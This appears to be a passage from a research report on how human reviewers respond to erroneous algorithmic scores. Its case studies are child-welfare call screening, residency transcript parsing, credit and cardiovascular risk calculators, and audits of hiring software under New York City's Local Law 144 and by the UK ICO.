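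A screener who ignored the scores would produce a similar pattern. Among cases with a displayed score of 12, those with understated scores have higher correct scores, so the calls about them will usually sound more serious. After the tool's launch, the county investigated 71% of the highest-risk cases, up from 58%, so screeners didn't ignore the tool entirely, but they clearly relied on other information too.

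Screeners could still find the correct facts in the call itself and in the county's records. Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018) reports, from interviews with screeners just before the launch, that a search of the county's data usually took 10 to 15 minutes and sometimes an hour or more. Some screeners searched for nearly every case, others for fewer than half, so many of the overrides were probably based on the call alone. The study of the overrides analysed decisions, not what screeners opened or suspected, so it can't show how often they detected errors.

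Screeners did think some scores were wrong. Hornby Zeller Associates surveyed them again in spring 2017, during the period of wrong scores, and 18 of the 21 replied. Of these, 72% thought a score seemed inaccurate occasionally and another 11% thought so a moderate amount of the time. Only half were confident that the tool could assess risk accurately. They doubted it because they were concerned that it could not account for a family's circumstances, such as services that were already helping. This concern was about the model, and addressing it would not have removed the zeros.

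It is not clear who found the fault. The follow-up says the county discovered it, but not how. The county's FAQ says that outside evaluations and the experience of screeners and supervisors highlighted "some issues", but it doesn't link any of them to the zeros. A screener may have reported the fault, but there is no direct evidence of this.

Before the launch, researchers checked that the county's system gave the same scores as their own version of the model. They used historical records, which may be why the check didn't reveal a fault in live queries. Managers also reviewed monthly quality reports, and the county later added a way for staff to report scores that seemed wrong.

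Another fault in the same tool was much easier to see. For the first four months, the tool displayed a score of 0 for newborns, although the scale runs from 1 to 20. The county fixed this by the end of November 2016, whereas the data with the hidden zeros run to December 2017. This single comparison is weak evidence, but it fits Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously.

The screen displayed the score without the facts used to calculate it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners might have found the fault if they had seen those facts. They also warn that screeners might then have trusted the displayed facts and stopped looking at the original records.

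### What the follow-up changed

The follow-up used regression models to compare cases with the same recalculated score, month, type of allegation and screener. It also tested whether the errors were random and found that they were not, because other facts about a case partly predicted how wrong its score would be. Neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the fault, so nobody knows exactly why the errors followed this pattern.

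Part of the gap between 60% and 30% reflects differences between the families rather than screeners correcting the score. Among cases with the same recalculated score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score had been too low. If screeners had only been correcting for the error, the odds should have been equal. The investigated cases with understated scores were also much more likely to lead to services or a reopened case. The fault seems to have affected families who were at greater risk than even the correct score indicated, so the screeners' decisions were good ones.

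The follow-up also changes how the 57% should be interpreted. With only about 41 wrongly labelled cases, the 95% confidence interval for that figure is roughly 42% to 72%, which includes the 66% for all labelled cases. The comparison was also a poor test of automation bias, because correctly labelled cases were riskier and warranted more investigations. Comparing wrongly labelled cases with similar unlabelled cases is more useful.

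On that comparison, a wrong label multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 2.4. The p-value was 0.02, above the researchers' threshold of 0.01. Investigations of wrongly labelled cases also seemed less likely to lead to services. De-Arteaga and colleagues now see a hint of automation bias, whereas the first paper reported that people resisted wrong labels.

They found the missing labels more reassuring. The county investigated high-risk cases at about the same rate with or without the label, but most of the cases without one had understated scores, and these were the riskier families. After adjustment for this difference, a missing label lowered the odds of an investigation by about 20%, which would reduce the overall rate for high-risk cases from 77% to about 73%. Some children may therefore have gone without an investigation because of the fault.

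Screeners' discretion had another benefit: it narrowed the racial gap in investigation rates. The county investigated 62% of cases involving black children and 53% of other cases. If it had used only the displayed scores to choose the same total number of cases, it would have investigated 66% and 51%.

### Two plausible scores for the same applicant

Researchers can run a deliberate experiment when neither of two scores is known to be worse. Lee, Alvero and colleagues ran one at a selective American university during the 2021–22 admissions cycle and reported it in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). They trained one model on a single year of past applications and another on two years. In one test on past applications, the one-year model ranked a randomly chosen admitted applicant above a randomly chosen rejected one 86.9% of the time, and the two-year model did so 87.8%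 of the time.

Each model scored applicants from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of applicants at each score. For each of 19,545 applications, admissions officers saw the score from one randomly chosen model, without knowing which model it was. The models' scores differed for 73.2% of the applicants.

When an applicant's two scores differed, the university admitted about 4.4% of applicants if officers saw the higher score and 4.0% if they saw the lower one. This difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant, and the experiment rules out an average effect much larger than one point. But even a one-point effect would be large at a university that admits so few people, because seeing the higher score would raise an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter.

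Lee and colleagues also looked at whether larger disagreements had larger effects and found no consistent pattern, but the signs appear to be reversed in half of their breakdown. For example, where the first model's score was three points higher, the university admitted 5.3% of applicants when officers saw the higher score and 1.6% when they saw the lower one, yet the paper lists this as a negative effect.

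With the signs corrected, the published rates suggest that scores may have had some influence. Among applicants whose two scores differed by two to six points, the university admitted about 4.2% when officers saw the higher score and 3.1% when they saw the lower one. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance in a planned comparison (p ≈ 0.01). But this comparison was not planned, and for gaps of one point and of five, the admission rate was lower when officers saw the higher score. The overall difference is a reason to be cautious about the null result, but it isn't good evidence that the scores had an effect.

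If the average effect is close to zero, officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have given it real weight but treated a 6 and a 7 as much the same. The second explanation would be less reassuring for someone like Ruiz, because a big error could still sway officers who ignore small differences.

The experiment tested whether a somewhat arbitrary forecast affected decisions, not whether officers would notice a data error, such as the software losing an applicant's grades. Although the two models' scores varied, both models used the applicant's data and neither score contradicted the file, so an officer who checked every fact would have found nothing to correct.

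The way the university used the score probably mattered too. The score was a rough guide to which files to read early, and a person reviewed every application. If the university had instead used a cut-off at 6, an applicant whom one model scored 5 and the other 7 would have been rejected or read depending on which model it used. Officers could not have corrected a score below the cut-off, because they would never have seen the file.

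### Miscalculated sentences in Maryland

Maryland judges receive a recommended sentence that court staff calculate on a worksheet, sometimes with mistakes. *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2012) used these mistakes to separate the influence of the recommendation from that of the crime. If two similar defendants have different recommendations only because of a mistake, a difference in their sentences probably comes from the recommendation.

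For violent offences, judges tended to discount mistakenly high recommendations but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones. An earlier version of the paper, from 2011, found errors in about 10% of the worksheets. For property crimes, it found no clear effect of errors on sentences, perhaps because judges see so many of these cases that they rely less on the recommendation.

Judges and call screeners seem to have resisted errors in opposite directions. In Allegheny County, screeners often investigated despite a score that was too low, and may have followed labels that were wrongly high. In Maryland, judges accepted wrongly low sentences more readily than wrongly high ones. People may resist an error more when following it would lead to the mistake they fear most, such as leaving a child in danger or imprisoning someone for too long. This is only a guess, because the two jobs differ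 in many other ways.

As in Allegheny County, the judges' resistance doesn't show that they found the error, because a judge can impose a shorter sentence without redoing the sum.

### Managers who overruled job tests

The evidence above suggests that experts' discretion is useful, but Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found the opposite in *Discretion in Hiring*, a study of 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could overrule it, for instance by hiring a yellow applicant when a green one was available.

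Introducing the test increased how long new workers stayed in the job by about 15%. Among managers with similar groups of applicants, those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. If the managers had been using valuable private knowledge, their exceptions should have led to better hires. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken.

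This is strong evidence against letting managers freely override a test that works, but it applies less well when the data are wrong. The study judged exceptions by their average result, so it could not identify any that managers made because an applicant's record was wrong. If such errors were rare, even excellent corrections would hardly affect the average. In Allegheny County, by contrast, more than three quarters of the displayed scores differed from the recalculated ones, so there were many more chances for useful overrides.

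The study's findings concern forecasts, as does Collins's argument for removing recruiters from simple predictions. A recruiter who points out that Ruiz's CV lists eight years of work is correcting a fact, and a ban on all exceptions would also prevent that correction.

### Why experts in the field seem less easily misled

In the laboratory experiments, many people followed a wrong aid even when the right answer was on the screen or one click away. Experts in the field studies seem much harder to mislead. The difference comes partly from how researchers measure success. They can count each person's mistakes in the laboratory, but in Allegheny County they compared rates across groups of cases and used another forecast as the benchmark. Among cases with understated scores displayed as 11 to 15, the county left about 40% uninvestigated, and nobody can tell how many of those decisions the wrong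 score caused.

The tasks also differ. A student in the capsule experiment had to identify a fault, so following the wrong diagnosis was a mistake. A call screener has to decide whether an investigation is worthwhile, and the risk score is only one consideration. Screeners will often depart from a score for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, and some of those departures will happen to correct an error.

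Screeners also heard the call before they clicked to produce the score, so they had separate information without making any effort to check the tool, and many had probably already formed a view. This may have protected them in the same way that making their own estimate first protected people in the apartment experiments. Other professionals also have information that an algorithm lacks. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, estimated that about two thirds of college advisers' interventions plausibly drew on such information, for example a student's money troubles, although they did not test wrong scores.

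Time and experience probably helped as well. The county says a typical case takes 30 to 60 minutes, while the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment spent less than half a minute on each application. Many screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people who start after such a tool is in place may not do as well, which is the loss of skill Bainbridge predicted.

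Screeners also had less reason to trust their tool. Only half of them had confidence in it, whereas the aid in the capsule experiment had usually been right until it failed. Workers who distrust a score will resist its errors even if they don't notice them. They will also resist the score when it is right, as did the European HR and banking professionals who would have earned more by following the AI.

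None of the studies varied these conditions one at a time, so they don't show which mattered most. A field setting is not enough by itself, since the managers in the 15 firms were also experienced and making real decisions.

The most important difference between these studies and hiring may be that in the studies somebody looked at every case. A screener took each call, an admissions officer reviewed each application, and a judge sentenced each defendant. Ruiz's recruiter reads only 20 of 200 applications. The studies give some reason to expect a sensible decision if the recruiter opened Ruiz's CV, but at rank 118 it goes unread.

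## Documented data errors and how they were found

Most of the experiments used correct input data, so evidence on real input errors comes mainly from complaints, company statements, regulators' notices and journalism. These sources are patchy, but they show how bad data reached reviewers and who eventually noticed it.

### Misread grades in residency applications

New doctors in the United States apply for residencies, the hospital training posts that follow medical school. Each application includes a transcript and a Medical Student Performance Evaluation (MSPE), a long letter from the applicant's school. Cortex, a program from Thalamus, organises these documents on screen. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which runs the national application service, gave every participating residency programme free access to Cortex from July 2025 and advertised that it cut screening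 time by an average of 50%.

A Cortex feature reads grades from transcripts. According to Thalamus' *Methodology for creation and processing of a novel Transcript Normalization Tool* (2025), a language model turns scanned pages into text, and another step picks out the grades for seven core clerkships, the main periods of supervised hospital work. Because schools grade so differently, Cortex also shows a percentile, set at the midpoint of all the students with the same grade.

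Suppose 30% of a class received honours, 40% a high pass and 30% a pass. A student with honours would be at the 85th percentile (70 + 15) and one with a high pass at the 50th (30 + 20). If the software misread "honours" as "high pass", the reviewer would see a middling grade beside a middling percentile. They would agree because the percentile is derived from the misread grade.

The season opened on 24 September 2025. Thalamus acknowledged in *Cortex Core Clerkship Grades and Transcript Normalization* (2025) that programmes and schools had reported errors in grades by 6 October. It later blamed poor or badly aligned scans and said the cause was misread text, not "AI hallucination". That distinction is weak, because a language model read the scanned pages, and the company warns in its own methodology that such models may fabricate structure from ambiguous transcripts.

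When Cortex could not read a transcript well enough, it showed a "View Transcript" link instead of a grade. One test of readability was whether the extracted text had enough characters. That test would catch a nearly blank page, but it would miss one wrong grade, which barely changes the character count.

The fullest company account is Thalamus' *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (16 October 2025). Thalamus said it had received ten reports of inaccuracies among more than 4,000 customer inquiries that season, and that reviewers had found the correct grade in the official documents in every case. It had rerun the affected transcripts through three language models and begun extracting grades from the MSPE as well, and it said accuracy was now above 99.3%. It also said that programmes could not filter, sort or automatically reject applicants by the extracted grades, and that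 only about 10% of residency programmes had so far used Cortex to evaluate and select applicants.

The lack of sorting in Cortex helped protect applicants, because a person had to read a misread grade before it could affect a ranking. On a points table like the one that scored Ruiz, the error would lower an applicant's rank before anyone saw it. *AI Transforms Otolaryngology* (Ahmed, Krane and colleagues, 2026) describes how programmes build their own scorecards in Cortex, on which several reviewers score each applicant and the software combines the results. A reviewer who believed a misread grade could still enter a low score, and a colleague looking at the total could not tell why it was low.

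Thalamus said it never intended the feature to be used on its own, and the screen included a reminder for reviewers to check the transcript. But its 2024 methodology listed "Analysis of grades without manual review of a transcript and/or MSPE" as a key feature, a line Thalamus dropped in 2025. Some of the advertised time saving presumably came from reviewers reading less of the original documents.

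Some doctors thought the problem was more serious than Thalamus did. A January 2026 editorial in the ear, nose and throat journal *The Laryngoscope* described "persistent errors" that could harm applicants and programmes, according to Futurism's summary of a WIRED investigation. *The Algorithm Ate My Residency (And Other Stories for Employers)*, an article by the law firm Kelley Drye, adds that physicians at a national meeting had seen applicants' grades change on the screen. Thalamus disputes the criticism, and its chief executive told WIRED that the display had got stuck because the user clicked too fast.

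If that explanation is right, Cortex had a second fault and may have briefly shown the wrong grades after extracting the right ones. The 99.3% figure would not include such errors, because the company calculated it by comparing extracted grades with a validation set. Users with hundreds of files to review are also the most likely to click too fast.

There is no good evidence that a wrong grade kept anyone from getting an interview. Thalamus said in October that it knew of no such case and had confirmed that the programmes concerned relied on the original documents. That is weak reassurance, since Wilson and colleagues found that recommendations influenced even people who thought they were poor.

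The best-known complaint, about a different problem, came from Chad Markey, a medical student who applied to 82 programmes and received many rejections. Markey suspected that Cortex penalised applicants for medical leave that their records described only as voluntary or personal. He used the company's patents to build a model of how such software might work, ran 6,000 invented applicants through it, and found that it favoured medically accurate descriptions of the leave. This result shows only how Markey's model behaves, though Futurism calls it "compelling evidence". Thalamus denies that it scored or ranked applicants that season. Five of the 82 programmes told WIRED that they had not used Cortex, and it is unclear how many of the other 77 had.

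### Why ten complaints are not an error rate

The 4,000 inquiries to Thalamus presumably included some about logins and interview schedules, so the ten reports among them don't establish an error rate of 0.25%. Another 4,000 inquiries about forgotten passwords would have halved that percentage.

Reviewers found the right grade in all ten cases, but that doesn't show how often reviewers miss errors. People report an error only after noticing it, so nearly every report will include the right answer, however many errors other reviewers missed.

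The accuracy figure is more useful. If 0.7% of grades are wrong, each applicant has seven, and errors are independent, then:

P(at least one wrong grade) = 1 − 0.993⁷ ≈ 4.8%

Not every school has all seven clerkships, and using the average of about 6.4 from the sample in the company's methodology would lower this estimate to 4.4%. Errors also probably cluster, because a crooked scan can spoil a whole transcript. At the extreme, if each applicant's grades were either all right or all wrong, only 0.7% of applicants would be affected. "Above 99.3%" also means that the true error rate was below 0.7%.

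However, that figure describes Cortex after the fixes. Thalamus said accuracy was consistent with earlier years but gave no number for the first weeks of the season. If accuracy in those weeks had been 97%, about 19% of applicants would have had at least one wrong grade.

Suppose 480 of 10,000 applicants have a wrong grade, and reviewers compare the grades with the transcript for a fifth of those 480, notice the error half of the time, and report a fifth of the errors they notice. The company would receive only about ten reports (480 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 9.6). It would also receive ten if there were only ten errors and reviewers reported every one, so it can't tell from the number of reports how many errors there are.

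Applicants could have spotted errors most easily because they knew their own grades, but they couldn't see what Cortex displayed. Thalamus advised them not to contact programmes about their transcripts. It also chose not to email all applicants, to avoid "unnecessary panic or confusion", and later apologised to those who would have wanted to know. It promised a portal where applicants could check their extracted grades the following season. In April 2026 the company was still developing such a dashboard, according to a newsletter from the Organization of Program Director Associations (OPDA, 2026).

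Complaints can also rise much faster than errors. *Texas used AI to grade its statewide test* (2026), from the conservative news outlet The Blaze, reports that requests to re-mark the state's school exams rose from 2,758 in 2024 to 64,489 in 2026. Marking is unlikely to have become 23 times worse. Families had become more suspicious of AI marking, and they got their $50 fee back if the score went up. The errors found were in the marking, not the input data. Re-marking raised about 20% of the scores reviewed, but that isn't the error rate for all exams, because people mostly request it when they expect a better result.

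### Three cases in which the reviewer saw only a score

In 2016, a New York parole board denied parole to Glenn Rodríguez despite his strong record of rehabilitation. The board had a high risk score for him from COMPAS, the program used in the anchoring experiments described earlier. The law scholar Rebecca Wexler described the case in a 2017 New York Times article, *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail*. Rodríguez reviewed his assessment and found an answer he believed was wrong, to a question about whether he had notable disciplinary problems. The answer is better described as disputed than as a typing error, because the question requires some judgment from the person filling in the form.

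Finding the wrong answer didn't get it corrected. The company that made COMPAS kept the weights secret, so Rodríguez couldn't show how much the answer had raised his score. In 2017 he went back to the parole board with the same score, argued for release despite it, and succeeded. Wexler thinks Rodríguez might have gone home much earlier if he could have challenged the calculation. This is plausible, but a parole board weighs many things, and nobody can say what it would have decided with a different score.

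In England, a fault of this kind may have affected far more people. GPs used the QRISK2 calculator to estimate a patient's chance of having a heart attack or stroke within ten years and to decide whom to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. The calculator took most of its inputs from the patient's record. In May 2016 Britain's medicines regulator announced that it was investigating wrong results from the calculator in SystmOne, a records system that about a third of English practices used. The software reportedly made errors when it converted coded entries in the record into inputs for the calculator, and the fault may have affected results since 2009.

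To a GP, a wrong score would have looked like any other percentage. If the screen showed 8% when the correct figure was 12%, the patient would have appeared to be below the 10% threshold at which guidelines then recommended offering a statin. Many GPs learned of the fault from official notices asking them to recheck patients. Newspapers reported that it might have affected up to 300,000 people. The regulator considered the risk to patients low. That may well be right, but individual harm would be very hard to trace, because someone who had a heart attack years after a wrongly low score would have no reason to suspect the software.

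Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus, sent lenders wrong credit scores from 17 March to 6 April 2022. A coding fault on an old server caused it to miscalculate values such as the age of a person's oldest account and the number of recent credit inquiries. Equifax said that scores shifted by 25 points or more for fewer than 300,000 people. Credit scores usually run from 300 to 850, so most of the wrong ones would have looked ordinary to lenders.

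Equifax identified the fault itself and told lenders, but most of the public learned of it only in August, from the press. The underlying credit reports were correct, so a borrower who followed the usual advice to check their report would have found nothing wrong. Equifax pointed out that a changed score doesn't necessarily change a lender's decision. One Florida woman sued, alleging that she was denied a car loan because her score was 130 points too low. In 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined Equifax $15 million, chiefly for mishandling disputes about credit reports, in an order that also covered the faulty scores.

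### How often the records themselves are wrong

Measuring an error rate requires checking records that nobody has complained about. In *Identifying inaccuracies on emergency medicine residency applications*, Katz, Shockley and colleagues (2005) checked 493 applications at nine residency programmes, most chosen at random, for false claims about publications, advanced degrees and membership of an honour society. They found at least one inaccuracy in 11.4% of applications, or 9.8% when they excluded harmless slips such as a wrong page number.

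These were errors in what applicants wrote about themselves, and some may have been deliberate. Even if Cortex copied such a claim perfectly, the file would still be wrong. The figure is two decades old, and it may be too high because the researchers counted a publication as inaccurate if they couldn't find it in databases or the journal. *Low Misrepresentation Rates of Scholarly Work* (Alwani, Sandelski and colleagues, 2020) examined 321 applications from the 2018–19 season and found little misrepresentation.

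Katz and colleagues had also planned to report every serious inaccuracy to the applicant's medical school and to the national matching programme. Their investigators were reluctant to do this, and no site reported receiving a corrected application. Busy reviewers probably report even fewer errors than these researchers, who had set out to report them but often didn't.

OPDA reports a Thalamus estimate that about 0.6% of applicants have a transcript grade that differs from the one in their MSPE because of data entry errors by schools. The stated margin of error is three percentage points, so the true figure could be close to zero or above 3%. Comparing the two documents also misses any wrong grade that the school copied into both.

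In a 2012 study by the Federal Trade Commission, 1,001 people checked their credit reports with the researchers' help and disputed the errors they found. The bureaus changed at least one report for 21% of participants, and the credit scores of 13% of participants changed as a result. About 5% moved into a better risk category, where they might get a cheaper loan, so most people with a confirmed error would have been treated much the same without it.

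The errors seem to be far more common in criminal background checks, which many employers buy. *The problem with criminal records* (Sarah Lageson and Robert Stewart, 2024) compared official state records with commercial checks on 101 people in New Jersey. Even in checks from companies that must follow federal accuracy rules, 60% of the people had at least one entry that didn't match their official record, and 90% were missing at least one official entry. The sample was small and everyone in it had a criminal record, so these rates don't apply to job applicants in general. Most applicants have no criminal record, although a company can still report someone else's record as theirs.

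### Which errors leave a record

The four cases differ in what the reviewer could see and in who found the fault.

| Case | What the reviewer saw | How long it lasted | Who found it | Established harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex | The wrong grade, with a link to the transcript | About three weeks, by the company's account | Programmes, schools and the company's own checks | None |
| Rodríguez | A high risk score | From the 2016 refusal until his release in 2017 | The prisoner himself | Possible delay in release |
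| QRISK2 | A percentage | Possibly seven years | Unclear; GPs heard through official notices | Wrong risk estimates; no known count of injuries |
| Equifax | A credit score | Three weeks | The company | Wrong scores sent to lenders; one alleged loan refusal |

Cortex reviewers saw the grade and could open the transcript beside it, and errors came to light within days. In the other three cases, reviewers saw only a score, and public accounts contain no sign that anyone traced the fault from an odd-looking score. As far as anyone knows, the same was true of the hidden zeros in Allegheny County. This fits the maze experiments, in which people caught more errors when they could compare the AI's answer directly with something on the screen. But four cases can't prove that such a comparison made the difference, and applicants and schools were also unusually alert in the weeks when Cortex was new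 to most programmes.

Some kinds of error are also more likely to become public. When a fault affects thousands of people, many of them have a chance to notice it, and the company may have to tell its customers. Rodríguez's case involved only one person, but he had the completed form and a strong reason to study it. An error in one applicant's file is less likely to be discovered if the applicant can't see the file.

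An error like Ruiz's would leave no sign in the employer's records, because neither she nor the recruiter would have a reason to complain. Cases like these four are good evidence of how wrong data get into scores and how people find them, but they can't show how often this happens because they exclude errors that nobody notices. Katz and colleagues could estimate a rate only because they opened files that nobody had questioned.

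## What audits of hiring tools test and what they miss

Auditors of hiring software could open applications that nobody had questioned, as Katz and colleagues did, but most use other methods. Some calculate pass rates from a tool's past results, some send it test applications from outside, and some inspect it with access that the vendor grants or the law requires. These audits have exposed serious problems, but most of them could miss an error like Ruiz's.

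### Pass rates under New York City's law

The best-known audit rule for hiring software is New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

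The law applies when an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so an employer whose recruiters look at both scores and CVs may conclude that it does not.

The auditor calculates a rate for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The rate is the share of people in the group who pass or, if the tool gives scores, the share who score above the median for everyone in the data. The audit must also report each group's impact ratio, which is its rate divided by the highest rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, but auditors often refer to the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact.

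Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and 400 from group A and 320 from group B deserve to pass. A parsing fault wrongly fails 10% of those 720. The effect on the ratio of the two groups' pass rates depends on whose CVs the parser misreads.

| Who the fault affects | Group A passes | Group B passes | Impact ratio | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 400 | 320 | 0.80 | 0 |
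| Both groups | 360 | 288 | 0.80 | 72 |
| Group B only | 400 | 288 | 0.72 | 32 |
| Group A only | 360 | 320 | 0.89 | 40 |

The fault that harms the most people leaves the ratio unchanged, and the one that affects only group A makes the tool look fairer. In general, if the fault wrongly fails a share e of the deserving applicants in each group, then:

new ratio = old ratio × (1 − e_B) / (1 − e_A)

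If a parser loses the same share of good applicants from each group, the ratio between the groups' selection rates doesn't change. A ratio of 0.80 would stay at 0.80 even if the parser lost half of the good applicants in each group. A fall to 0.72 would alert the auditor to a problem but wouldn't show whether the parser caused it, because a biased model could produce the same figure from perfect data.

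The number of people who pass may not fall either. If the employer always interviews the top 720, other applicants take the 72 places.

An audit that counts every score above the median as a success can also miss data errors. If the parser had lost only Ruiz's five years at the bus company, her score of 62 might have put her around 50th of the 200 applicants. The recruiter would never have opened her CV, but the audit would have counted her as a success because she was in the top half. Ties aside, half of the applicants always score above the median, however many records are wrong.

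### What employers published

Few employers have posted audits. In the law's first months, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices to candidates. They called a missing report "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or has decided that it doesn't apply.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for reports and found 44 by November 2024, covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a report. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits.

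Many of the ratios are uncertain because applicants often don't state their race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 applicants known to belong to one group, and the highest group's rate is 45%. The reported ratio is 0.89 (40%/45%). If another 20 applicants of unknown race all belonged to the first group, its true rate could be anywhere from 33% (40/120, if none of them were selected) to 50% (60/120, if all were), and its ratio anywhere from 0.74 to 1.11. When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed enough information, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, and under a milder assumption the figure was 28%.

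Some audits also contained data errors. Employers published several tables in which a group's selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied, an error they could have found by dividing two numbers in the same table. The law also lets auditors use test data when there are too few real applicants, and one audit used randomly generated scores, which can't show how the tool treats anyone.

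In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city hotline never reached the department. The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

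Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had already published an audit, so the review couldn't find employers that should have published one but hadn't. The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up ways of looking for violations without a complaint. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

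Local Law 144 was still in force in late November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), and enforcement may soon get tougher. The department has a new commissioner and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. In the autumn it warned companies about algorithmic decisions that might harm workers. But even perfect enforcement would only make the statistics on race and sex more reliable, because the law doesn't require anyone to compare a CV with the data the software took from it.

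### Ten identical applications

An outsider can test hiring software by applying for jobs, ideally ones the outsider has posted. Privacy International, a campaign group, did this in early 2026 with free trials of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. Its *Technical Annex* (2026) describes how staff created ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. Two staff members then sent the same CV to all ten listings for one of the jobs. They repeated the test with CVs that ChatGPT had written from the job advert and a list of their previous jobs.

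The scores are in Privacy International's *Humanless Resources*. Each row of the table covers ten identical applications.

| Platform | Job | CV | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talenteria | Legal officer | Own | 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 |
| Talenteria | Legal officer | ChatGPT | Up to 0.44 points apart |
| Talenteria | Technologist | Own | 1.9 to 3.3 out of 10 |
| Talenteria | Technologist | ChatGPT | 4.57, except for one 4.4 |
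| Manatal | Technologist | Own | 28% for eight of the ten |
| Manatal | Technologist | ChatGPT | From 55% to 78% |

Differences this large can decide who gets an interview. When the testers set a cut-off of 6 on Talenteria, the same legal officer CV fell below it twice and otherwise scored above it. The platform also applied the cut-off inconsistently, rejecting two technologist applications that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score.

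Talenteria also offered video interviews with an AI interviewer. The testers gave scripted answers in 16 sessions, and the legal officer's identical answers scored between 4.9 and 6.0. The interviewer sometimes asked the same question twice, and the testers couldn't tell which answer counted towards the score.

Talenteria (2026) acknowledged that AI scoring may vary somewhat and said it had since moved to newer models and let recruiters replace a score with their own. Manatal did not reply. The test covered two people's CVs on trial accounts, so it shows that these tools could be unstable but not how often employers encountered the problem. Talenteria also said it releases a new version about once a month, so a yearly audit could describe software a dozen versions out of date.

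### Unstable scores and wrong inputs

An unstable score doesn't necessarily mean there was an input error. The testers sent the same file each time, so either the software extracted different facts from it or the model scored the same facts differently. The testers can't tell which from the final scores alone, although the second is a familiar problem with language models.

An input error can be consistent. If Ruiz applied ten times with her two-column CV and the parser lost her dates every time, the points table would give her 47 every time. The software would pass a test that checked only for consistency. An employer could reduce random variation by averaging several scores for each CV, but Ruiz's average would still be 47.

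One of the ChatGPT CVs came closer to being a test of missing data. Its education section contained the placeholder "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]" instead of a degree, but both platforms scored it higher than the staff member's own CV. However, the two CVs also differed in wording, and the ChatGPT one repeated the language of the advert. To find out how the missing degree affected the score, the testers would have needed to submit the ChatGPT CV both with and without a degree.

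Another result looks more like a model error. A test applicant said they knew Rust, JS, C++, Python and SQL. The expected answer was Java, C++, C#, Python and JavaScript. "JS" is a common abbreviation for JavaScript, so the applicant named three of the five expected languages. Talenteria had the applicant's exact words but gave the answer one star out of four and marked it "No match".

Outside auditors can better test for input errors by submitting the same facts in a different file. Alene Rhea, Julia Stoyanovich and colleagues did this in *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction in AI hiring* (2022), an audit of Crystal and Humantic AI, two tools that claimed to infer a job applicant's personality from sources such as a résumé. Crystal often gave the same résumé different personality scores depending on whether it was a PDF or plain text. Humantic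 AI often linked applicants to the wrong data and kept the link.

These results are several years old and are weak evidence about current products, but the method is still useful. If a two-column CV and a one-column CV with the same facts receive very different scores, the layout has probably affected how the software reads them. The tester has to score each version several times, because Talenteria's scores for one unchanged file differed by as much as 1.73 points. Even a clear difference doesn't show which score is right or which fact the software lost.

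### What regulators can inspect

Britain's ICO, which can look inside companies, audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools and made nearly 300 recommendations, summarised in its November 2024 *AI in recruitment outcomes report*. Some tools inferred applicants' gender and ethnicity, often from their names. These inferences introduced data errors, and the ICO considered them too inaccurate for monitoring bias. An impact ratio that relies on them could be wrong even if every selection decision were recorded correctly.

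Auditors with this kind of access could trace a CV through the software, but the published findings mostly concern the suppliers' practices and give no error rate for applicants' data. The ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, however, gives examples of unfairness that include software wrongly eliminating qualified candidates or wrongly deciding that someone has no right to work in the UK.

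The ICO's 2026 work focuses on whether a person really makes the decision. According to Tech Times' *ICO Tells UK Employers* (2026), the ICO considers the decision to be made by software if a manager reviews only an automated shortlist and lacks the time, information or authority to override it. The ICO also wrote to 16 organisations that it thought were probably breaking the rules, and they agreed to act on its recommendations. The article describes the employers behind *Recruitment rewired* as "audited", but they volunteered their evidence, so the findings did not come from inspections.

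The ICO would treat Ruiz's rejection as the software's decision, and she could ask for a person to review it. A review would help only if she asked for one and the reviewer compared her CV with the stored data. The ICO also expects employers to test for bias and review it monthly, according to Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026). But a bias review can miss a parsing fault, as the New York audits can.

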